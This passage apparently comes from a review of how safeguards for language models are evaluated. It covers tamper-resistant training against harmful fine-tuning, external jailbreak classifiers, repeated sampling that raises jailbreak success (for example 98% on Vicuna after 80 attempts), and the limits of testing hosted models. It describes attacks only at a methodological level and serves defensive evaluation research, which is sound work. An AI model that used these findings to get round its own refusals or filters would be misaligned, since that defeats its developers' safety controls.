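TAR is harder to judge. The released version lowered the worst score across all attacks by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on a general-knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. The retrained version lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same base model and had no effect on the other two. Because one figure is a worst case and the other an average, they can't be compared to check whether the retrained version matches the released one. TAR may have had no effect on Qwen3-8B because of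 the model itself or because TAR's inventors chose the settings for Llama.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how much tuning could help two of the retrained safeguards. They weakened the tampering attack, searched for settings that best resisted it, and compared these with the defaults. With the same tuning procedure, the safeguard Booster improved from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

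Against the full-strength attack, every version, tuned or not, still scored at least 0.82. This is good evidence that the default settings were not the only reason these safeguards failed. It is not quite proof, because the search had optimised the settings against the weaker attack. Two other safeguards, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' scores on the general-knowledge test from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09. A drop this large suggests unsuitable settings at least as much as a bad method.

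Released safeguards, like released image defences, are hard to compare when each is built on a different base model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* evaluates a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with an added safeguard. Any difference in their results could come from the safeguard, the size or the model family.

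### Classifiers that sit outside the model

A separate classifier can screen the prompts going into a language model or the answers coming out. It needs no retraining when the language model changes, so an evaluator can test the same released weights with many models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences that screen or rewrite text, using nine open and hosted models in total. They found that no single defence was best everywhere, though some combinations worked well. They did not test safeguards trained into the language model itself, so their results can't be used to compare the two kinds.

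Luo and Han applied the defences to four models, but chose which to recommend mostly from results on the two older ones, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which are easy to jailbreak. This makes differences between classifiers easier to see, but it may also exaggerate a classifier's value for a better-defended model, which would have refused many of the same prompts anyway. The other two were newer hosted models.

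Two papers from 2025 compare their own trained-in safeguards with ready-made classifiers. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* trains a model to check its intended answer before giving it, and reports better average resistance to jailbreaks than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier that OpenAI has released. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* trains a model to work out what the user intends, and compares it with Llama-Guard-3, which has public weights, and OpenAI's hosted Moderation service. One jailbreak method still succeeded more than half the time against models protected by either classifier.

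In both papers, the researchers trained their own safeguard but used existing classifiers without further training. The training data for the first safeguard included some of the jailbreak types used in the test, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20b received only a written policy. The results show that an off-the-shelf classifier may not be enough. They are weaker evidence that safeguards trained into a model are better in principle, because nobody had trained the classifiers on the same jailbreaks.

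The number of attempts per request can matter as much as the choice of defence. Language models' output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single tests misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Luo and Han measured how often harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded at least once within a fixed number of attempts.

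| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 11% |

A comparison that gave one safeguard 5 attempts and another 80 could measure little besides the difference in attempts.

### Hosted models

Companies run many of the most capable language models on their own computers, and outsiders can only send prompts and read answers. Abad and colleagues write that users can take such a model only "as-is". Outsiders cannot retrain it without its safeguard to obtain a matched baseline, and they often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model's weights or from a separate filter, so the test measures the whole service.

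Outsiders also cannot keep a copy of the model, so a lower score under a new attack may be due to changes the company has made to the weights, the filter or the hidden instructions since the earlier test, rather than to the attack. Running the old and new attacks on the same day compares them fairly, but cannot show whether the earlier published figure was right.

The same weakness affects tests that use a hosted model to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B judged about equally well, but noted that GPT-4 was "expensive to query and subject to change". An evaluator who uses Llama-3-70B can keep its weights and rescore old answers years later.

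Chang and colleagues' results suggest a way to detect some changes in a hosted model. The pattern of refusals on a random set of 50 jailbreak prompts identified a model's pretraining run among 75 in 98% of cases. An outsider could send such a set before each evaluation and compare the patterns. The method has not been shown to work on hosted models, where a new filter could change the pattern even if the model stayed the same. It would also tend to miss a new model made by repeating the safety training on the same base model, since such copies behave almost identically. Even when testers detect a change, they can return to the old model only if the company keeps dated versions available to them.
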